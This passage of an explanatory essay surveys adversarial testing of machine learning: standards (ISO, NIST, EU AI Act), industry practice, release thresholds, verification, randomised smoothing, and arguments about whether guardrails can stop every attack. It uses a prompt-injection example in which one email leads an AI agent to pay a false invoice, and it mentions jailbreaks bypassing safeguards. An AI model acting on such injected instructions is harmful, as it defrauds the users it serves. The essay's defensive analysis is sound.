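The full text of the ISO/IEC document costs 159 Swiss francs, but the opening pages of the final draft are free. The contents list includes clauses on specialist tests for AI models and data quality, and on specialist coverage measures. The term "adversarial testing" doesn't appear in the list.

A planned part of the same series, TS 42119-7, will give guidance on red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers. It was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a certification company that sells AI testing. SGS expects part 7 to set out structured adversarial testing for robustness, security and misuse. It expects part 8, on systems that answer text prompts with text, to include red teaming among its methods.

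ISTQB, an organisation that certifies software testers, included a section on adversarial attacks and data poisoning in the first version of its AI testing syllabus, from 2021. The syllabus sets out what candidates have to learn for an exam, but it doesn't oblige their employers to run any particular test.

### NIST's taxonomy

The US standards agency NIST has focused on giving testers a common vocabulary. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), numbered SP 2400-102, which classifies attacks and defences and defines the terms for them. The public can comment until 18 December 2026, so the final version may differ.

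NIST has worked on this classification for at least seven years. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote an early draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. In 2023 NIST replaced it with the first draft in a series called AI 100-2. The latest edition in that series is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The new draft builds on the series, and its five authors all worked on the 2025 edition.

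The main change is the new draft's focus, which NIST (2026) describes as attacks on agents. NIST has also added a separate index of those attacks. It calls the systems "SI", for "Super Intelligence", but the name is misleading because the draft's listed topics include chatbots and long-established attacks such as data poisoning.

The taxonomy keeps the main headings of the 2025 edition. A tester could use them to describe a prompt injection against an email assistant:

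| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of machine learning | a language model that can read email and make payments |
| Stage | in use, after training has finished |
| Goals and objectives | steal money by making the agent pay a false invoice |
| Capabilities | send the user one email |
| Knowledge | which assistant the user has, but not its weights or filters |

If two laboratories fill in the table differently, readers can see that their success rates aren't directly comparable. NIST wants the taxonomy to inform other standards and future practice guides, but nobody has to use it.

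### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly names adversarial examples. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Developers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including those that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

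Article 15 requires protection but doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer might rely on a hardened model, a detector or both. It also doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a level of robust accuracy. The words "where appropriate" let a developer argue that adversarial inputs aren't a relevant risk for a particular system.

Article 9 of the Act also requires developers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, but the Act doesn't specify how high those thresholds should be. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which developers have tested the system.

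The Act also divides the subject differently from most researchers. In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, so a test with blurred images is evidence of it. Resistance to attackers, which gradient attacks test, belongs to cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares the Act with machine learning research, identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions, and aims to bring the legal terms closer to those researchers use.

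The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits prompt injection well because the attacker is an outsider, but it fits jailbreaks less well because the attacker is usually an authorised user. The list of attacks in the same paragraph isn't limited to unauthorised third parties, so a court could read the duty as either including or excluding jailbreaks.

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise all have applied by August 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The wording of Article 15 is the same as before, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows, but the dates are now:

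| High-risk system | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, and safety components of those products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | through separate machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market when the duty starts | only after a significant change in design |
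| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company that first sells a face-identification system to private customers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the company waits until January 2028, it must meet Article 15 from the start.

The European Union has told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Officials who write aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

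The amendment also clarifies that a system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A model that stops lift doors from closing on passengers would qualify, but one that only shortens waiting times would not.

The standards meant to supply the technical detail that the Act leaves out are late, and the lawmakers acknowledge that this has made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Until the standards and measurement methods exist, developers and regulators have little official guidance on how strong an attack a system should withstand.

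Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The purpose is to identify and reduce large-scale risks, so these tests are likely to resemble jailbreak tests more than tests with slightly altered images. Like Article 15, Article 55 sets no passing score.

### What practitioners do

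Early evidence suggested that few companies were ready to test for attacks. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), 25 of 28 organisations told Kumar, Nyström and colleagues that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews predate the widespread use of language models, so the share could be very different now.

Companies may have put so little effort into this because of the kinds of attacks they face. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues use three industry case studies to argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial inputs. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar point with their example of an attacker who knocks over a stop sign.

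This is a good reason to try simple attacks first, but a weak reason to leave out gradient attacks. A tester uses gradients to find errors efficiently, and an attacker may find some of the same errors by trial and error. Known incidents are also limited evidence of what attackers will do once the simple tactics stop working.

Open-source code shows developers' habits more directly. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues started with 3,257 GitHub projects and kept 398 that trained their own models, had some popularity and a substantial history, and had been active since May 2020. A language model then picked out 2,018 files that tested machine learning and sorted them by main testing strategy, using a list of 15 that included adversarial testing.

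Developers relied heavily on smoke tests, which check that a program runs at all, and on checks against fixed rules. They usually wrote these tests themselves with general-purpose libraries and rarely used specialised tools. Cannavale and colleagues also surveyed 100 practitioners, who pointed to the effort of integrating such tools and their poor fit with existing workflows.

The sorting was only roughly accurate. In a hand-checked sample, the method found 34 of the 48 genuine test files, and about three in ten of the files it selected didn't belong. When two of the researchers classified 35 files by strategy, their labels matched the language model's on only 17, although they considered its other answers plausible. The study therefore supports broad conclusions about common practices better than exact percentages. It also can't cover attacks that a company's security team runs privately.

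*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers in different fields about testing models that change over time. Their difficulties included regression faults (where a new version fails at something the old one did correctly), differences between a model's behaviour in development and in use, and collecting test data. An earlier study, *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022), drew on 87 survey responses and seven interviews. According to Cannavale and colleagues, it also found that collecting test data was a major problem.

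According to Kao and colleagues, the developers in You and colleagues' study also found testing tools hard to adopt, partly because few worked well with other software. Kao and colleagues built ADEPT to solve this problem, so they have an interest in stressing it, but Cannavale and colleagues' survey found similar barriers. The complaint is mainly about tools for measuring coverage. Public libraries of attacks exist, but a team still has to connect them to its own model and data.

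### A pass threshold in the release process

Developers can make adversarial testing routine by running it automatically whenever they change a model. In *Automating Adversarial Robustness Testing of DNN Models*, Negura (2022) recommends adding it to the system that already builds and tests a company's software. Negura worked at NavInfo Europe, which makes a platform for this purpose and focuses on computer vision for cars.

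In this proposal, the release system calls the testing platform, which generates adversarial inputs using attacks and settings the tester has chosen. The model then passes or fails on a single robustness score. Negura doesn't suggest a threshold for passing. The presentation also mentions practical obstacles, such as incompatible software frameworks and datasets that organise their files and labels differently.

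A single threshold is easy to automate, but the result can depend on chance when a model's true robust accuracy is close to the threshold. Suppose a company requires a robust accuracy of at least 60% and tests each version on 500 seeds drawn at random from a large collection. A version whose true robust accuracy is 62% will fail about one time in six, and one at 58% will pass about one time in five. If the developers of the 58% version may draw new seeds and try again, they have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company should record every run and decide in advance whether to allow a second attempt.

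Testing every version on the same 500 seeds makes it easier to spot a regression. The tester attacks each version afresh and counts the seeds whose result has changed. In this example, the old version resists attacks on 310 seeds, or 62%:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that only the old version resists | 25 | 40 |
| Seeds that only the new version resists | 20 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy of the new version | 61% | 56% |

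If an update made no real difference, each changed seed would be equally likely to have improved or worsened. For update A, the chance of at least 25 of the 45 changes being for the worse would be about 28%, so there is little evidence of harm. For update B, the chance of at least 40 of the 50 changes being for the worse would be less than 1 in 10,000. Update B fails the 60% threshold anyway, but the same comparison would detect a decline from 75% to 69%, which the threshold would miss.

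Developers may gradually tune a model to the seeds they use every day, so the company can keep a second set for the final test before release, when it also runs the slower attacks. The daily check needs only enough seeds and attacks to catch a large decline in robustness quickly.

An automatic check can also wrongly pass a model. If an update masks the gradients, robust accuracy under the usual attacks may jump from 62% to 85% even though the model is no harder to fool. Someone who can design an adaptive attack should therefore review large unexplained improvements as well as failures. The company also needs to repeat the test when researchers publish stronger attacks, even if the model hasn't changed. NIST (2026) uses a mathematical proof to argue for continuous monitoring and updates after release.

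## What does a passed adversarial test establish?

An input that breaks a model proves the model isn't robust at that seed, as long as the input is valid and keeps the seed's label. Anyone can check this by running the model on the input, without trusting the attack that produced it. A failed attack proves much less, because some other input within the budget may still break the model. The robust accuracy measured on a set of seeds is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for those seeds. For the k-winners-take-all model, measured robust accuracy fell from 52.4% to 18.5% and then to 7.4% as testers used better attacks.

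### Testing and verification

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot write that a tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but someone responsible for security wants to be confident that at most n exist. They therefore distinguish testing, which means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, from verification, which means producing a compelling argument that the system won't misbehave under a very broad range of conditions.

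Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot consider tests on natural inputs good enough for traditional uses of machine learning, but think security needs verification that covers the unusual inputs an attacker would craft. When they wrote, models broke so easily that testing was enough to expose the flaws. They expected verification to matter more as defences improved.

By Goodfellow and Papernot's own reasoning, high accuracy against an attack shows only that a defence resists that attack. But in the same article they promote CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and write that high accuracy against one of its attacks would show conclusively that a defence is strong. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated all 13 of the defences they re-tested, which supports the more cautious view.

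A tester can use attacks and verification together to find a range for the true figure. Suppose the results for 1,000 seeds are:

| Result | Seeds |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any attack | 100 |
| Broken by an attack | 250 |
| Proved robust | 520 |
| Neither broken nor proved robust | 130 |

The model's true robust accuracy on these seeds is between 52% and 65%. Better attacks could lower the upper bound, and better verification could raise the lower one. Reporting only the 65% would count all 130 undecided seeds as passes.

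### Proving that no change within the budget works

Many verification programs use bound propagation. They start with the range of values each input number can take within the budget, then calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the true class has the highest score throughout the resulting ranges, the model is robust at that seed.

A very small network shows the main difficulty. It has one input, x, and two neurons that output max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The network subtracts both outputs from 1.5, and its final output is "yes" if the result is above zero. The seed is x = 0, and the budget allows any x between −1 and 1.

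Each neuron's output can be anything from 0 to 1, so treating the two ranges separately gives a lower bound on the score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound neither proves that the answer stays "yes" nor reveals a failure. At least one of the two neurons outputs 0 for any input, so the true lowest score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

Linear bounds solve this by expressing each limit in terms of x. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 whatever x is, so the score is at least 0.5 and the network is robust at this seed.

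In a deep network, even linear bounds can become too loose. The program then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts. In the example, it could treat positive and negative values of x separately. Within each half, one neuron is always at zero and the other follows a straight line, so the calculation is exact. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every part, found a failure or run out of time. If the outcome depends on whether each of 30 neurons is active, there can be more than a billion combinations.

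Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest between such programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The tasks included:

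| Task | Size of network, in parameters | Time limit per case |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds |
| Larger photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds |

The largest network in the contest was an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its cases ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image.

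Verification has become much faster. When researchers first checked the collision-avoidance networks, some cases took days and others never finished, while the 2025 contest allowed less than two minutes per case. But the method still has far to go. The vision transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the perturbation budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

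The contest compares verification programs on difficult cases, so the share of cases a program solves isn't a model's robust accuracy. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the task, left out images that a strong gradient attack could break and images that a simpler verification method could easily handle. The results therefore can't show how robust the networks are on ordinary photographs.

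The sentence task also shows how narrow a proof can be. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network classifies that list. The proof covers all lists inside a box drawn around the lists for known rewordings of a sentence. If an attacker finds a new rewording whose list falls outside the box, the proof doesn't cover it, even if the meaning is the same.

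Verification programs can have bugs too. The contest therefore includes a task in which every case has a hidden counterexample that gradient attacks struggle to find. A program that reports a proof for any of these cases is probably faulty. The next contest, announced for July 2026 in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), should produce newer results.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. Developers build a new classifier around the old one. For each input, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the old classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

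Suppose the noise in each number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a probability of at least p, which is above one half. No change to the input with a 2-norm below R can then alter the new classifier's answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. With p = 60%, it is only 0.06, and at 50% there is no guarantee at all.

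This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance from an input to the nearest error of a linear model. Smoothing turns it into a guarantee for any network, because a straight boundary is the worst case. If the input moves a distance d straight towards such a boundary, the label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half at d = R. With any other shape of boundary, moving the input the same distance lowers the probability by no more.

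If the developers also know that no other label has a probability above q, they can use a formula that often gives a larger radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

With σ = 0.25, p = 60% and q = 10%, the radius rises from 0.06 to 0.19.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from samples and state their confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At that confidence level, up to one guarantee in 1,000 may be wrong on average. More noise could give a larger radius but also makes the images harder to classify.

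*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) guaranteed the correct label for 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes of up to 0.5 in the 2-norm. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using an image-generation model to remove the random noise that smoothing adds before an ordinary classifier labelled the picture.

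A limit of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet photograph, which usually enters the network as 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes them all by the same amount, each can change by only 0.5 / √150,528 = 0.0013, or about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the usual infinity-norm budgets, although it does cover much larger changes to a few pixels.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a company certifies that version but deploys the original network to save computing time, its users don't get the protection.

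### Estimates from random samples

Testers can also draw random changes within the budget and estimate what share of them break the model. If the true share is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit on q, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 samples, the limit is 0.0998%, so at most about one random change in 1,000 makes the model fail. This limit is useful if the changes occur at random, as with sensor errors. But an attacker needs only one change that works. In the 10,000-feature model, fewer than one random change in 10⁵⁴² would alter the answer, yet an attacker could calculate one that did.

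Random sampling can miss a region of allowed changes even when the region covers 99% of the allowed range for every number in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so such a region contains only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about one part in 26 trillion, of all the allowed changes. A tester who drew 3,000 random samples would almost certainly miss it.

Two of the programs in the 2025 contest used sampling. NNV has a statistical method that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which came last of the seven ranked programs, samples inputs evenly across the budget and then searches for more extreme results nearby. If it finds no failure, it can report that the model is safe, but its developer describes this verdict as "high-confidence but unsound".

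A separate calculation gives the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of seeds. If a model withstands the attacks on 70% of 1,000 randomly chosen seeds, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.028

The result is therefore 70%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

This margin describes how much the result might vary if the tester ran the same attacks on other seeds from the same source. In the example with 520 proved seeds and 650 that survived the attacks, allowing for the choice of seeds widens the range from 52–65% to about 49–68%. The margin doesn't allow for weak attacks. Some of the published figures that Croce and Hein re-tested were more than 30 points too high, and a larger sample wouldn't have corrected them.

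The 70% figure is also an average over seeds, and an attacker may be free to choose the seed. An attacker who has ten randomly chosen photographs, and needs the model to give any wrong answer on just one of them, has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% chance of succeeding with the known attacks.

### Must every classifier fail somewhere?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the usual claims of robustness are mistaken in principle. They prove that every classifier with real-valued inputs fails the local robustness test at some input, however small the allowed perturbation, unless it gives every input the same output.

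This result holds because the label has to change somewhere between two inputs with different labels, and even the smallest budget around that point includes inputs with both labels. A global definition can't compare labels for the same reason. The result also holds for inputs that change in steps, such as pixel values, if the budget allows at least one step.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input. Its training data puts 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The trained model switches classes at about 0.6946. A tester who tries only the training points will find it robust for any budget below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the switch. But at 0.6946 it fails for every budget above zero.

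Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that nobody can certify a classifier's robustness. They also criticise the verification contest for sampling the inputs it checks, because samples can miss the points where the classifier fails. They argue that any classifier declared locally robust is certain not to be.

The proof is correct, but this last conclusion confuses robustness at one input with robustness at every input. The classifier is robust at 0.7 for a budget of 0.005, whatever happens at 0.6946, but it isn't robust at every possible input, however many local tests it passes. Programs in the contest have to settle claims about a stated network, input and budget, not whether a whole classifier is robust.

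Izza and Marques-Silva's case against certification depends on a strict reading of a common definition, which says that for any input, one can easily get a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set" around it. They take this set to have the same fixed size for every input, a requirement no useful classifier can meet. Randomised smoothing instead calculates a separate radius for each input. The radius shrinks to zero at the boundary between two labels, where no such guarantee is possible.

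A failure at a model's decision boundary isn't necessarily a fault. If someone gradually redraws a 5 as a 6, a good classifier has to change its answer at some stage. People will be unsure about the shapes in between, so these have no clear label for the model to preserve. The boundary is a fault if it comes too close to inputs that people can confidently label.

Tests at chosen seeds can measure this. In the one-input example, a classifier that switched at 0.55 would have its boundary at least 0.15 from every training point, compared with 0.0054 for the trained model. The theorem applies to both classifiers, since each fails at its own boundary. The classifier that switched at 0.55 would pass a test at the five training points with a budget of 0.1, but the trained model would fail it.

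Testers can draw their seeds from the inputs a model is likely to receive, but Izza and Marques-Silva argue that testers have to infer what is likely from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that an unlikely input can still occur. Goodfellow and Papernot had raised a similar concern, that nobody can list all future natural inputs. A pass on 1,000 representative seeds therefore supports an estimate of robustness on similar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model is robust at the next one.

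Izza and Marques-Silva still think robustness tools can help explain predictions. If a tool proves that, with some features held fixed, no allowed change to the others can alter the model's answer, then the fixed features are enough to explain that answer.

### Can a finite set of safeguards stop every attack?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a broader claim about language models. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and in June NIST, where Vassilev works, announced it as proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Guardrails here include any safeguards around or inside the model, such as filters and rules.

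Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and that its operator has a policy that blocks certain prompts. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. In the main version, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited.

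The proof adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It works as follows:

1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some blocked prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it.
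3. This program needs a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then have output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify a proof of the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many prompts.

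This shows that some truths about blocked prompts have no proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev then concludes that every policy will let through some adversarial prompts that make the system output forbidden information, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable truths are about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The proof also uses only prompts that the policy blocks, so it gives no example of one that gets through.

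A system that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample. It meets all of the theorem's assumptions, and some truths about the prompts it blocks are still unprovable, but no prompt can bypass its refusal. Such a system is useless, but usefulness is not one of the assumptions.

Vassilev also argues, less formally, that a finite set of rules can't cover the unlimited ambiguity of human language. But a single rule, such as "reject any prompt that contains a digit", can cover infinitely many prompts. The difficulty is blocking harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones that look similar, and the proof doesn't address this.

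A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but its proof has a further gap. If every blocked prompt has a short program that outputs it, the statement about program length is false for all of these prompts. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove. Also, if there are finitely many possible prompts, a finite table could in principle list the right response to each. Nobody could build such a table because resources are limited, which has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

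*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower limit that bears more directly on filters. For some language models, certain harmful prompts can't be distinguished from harmless ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on stated cryptographic assumptions and requires the filter to accept harmless prompts, which excludes a system that refuses everything. The researchers constructed these models for the proof, so the result doesn't show that every model has this weakness.

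Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that decides whether computer programs may run. If a program breaks a prohibition, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm this by watching it run, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. A time limit makes every case decidable, but a checker that is always right must still take almost the full time limit on some programs.

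Adversarial tests have the same asymmetry, and a fixed budget has a similar effect. With a budget of 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers can take at most 17 values, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. Nobody could try them all, but a verification program can sometimes prove that none of them changes the label. Vassilev's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof or cast doubt on one that already exists.

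The theorem also doesn't predict the result of a test with a limited number of prompts. If 200 attempts fail, it gives no probability that the next one will succeed and no estimate of how long an attacker would need. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt.

Vassilev recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their safeguards against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Shade's success against Claude Fable 5.1 in most of its coding scenarios is more direct evidence that these steps are necessary.

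Vassilev's stated aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Testers can help measure progress towards this by reporting the number of attempts, computing time and hours of expert work spent before the first successful attack. If no attack succeeded, the same figures show how much effort the system has withstood so far.
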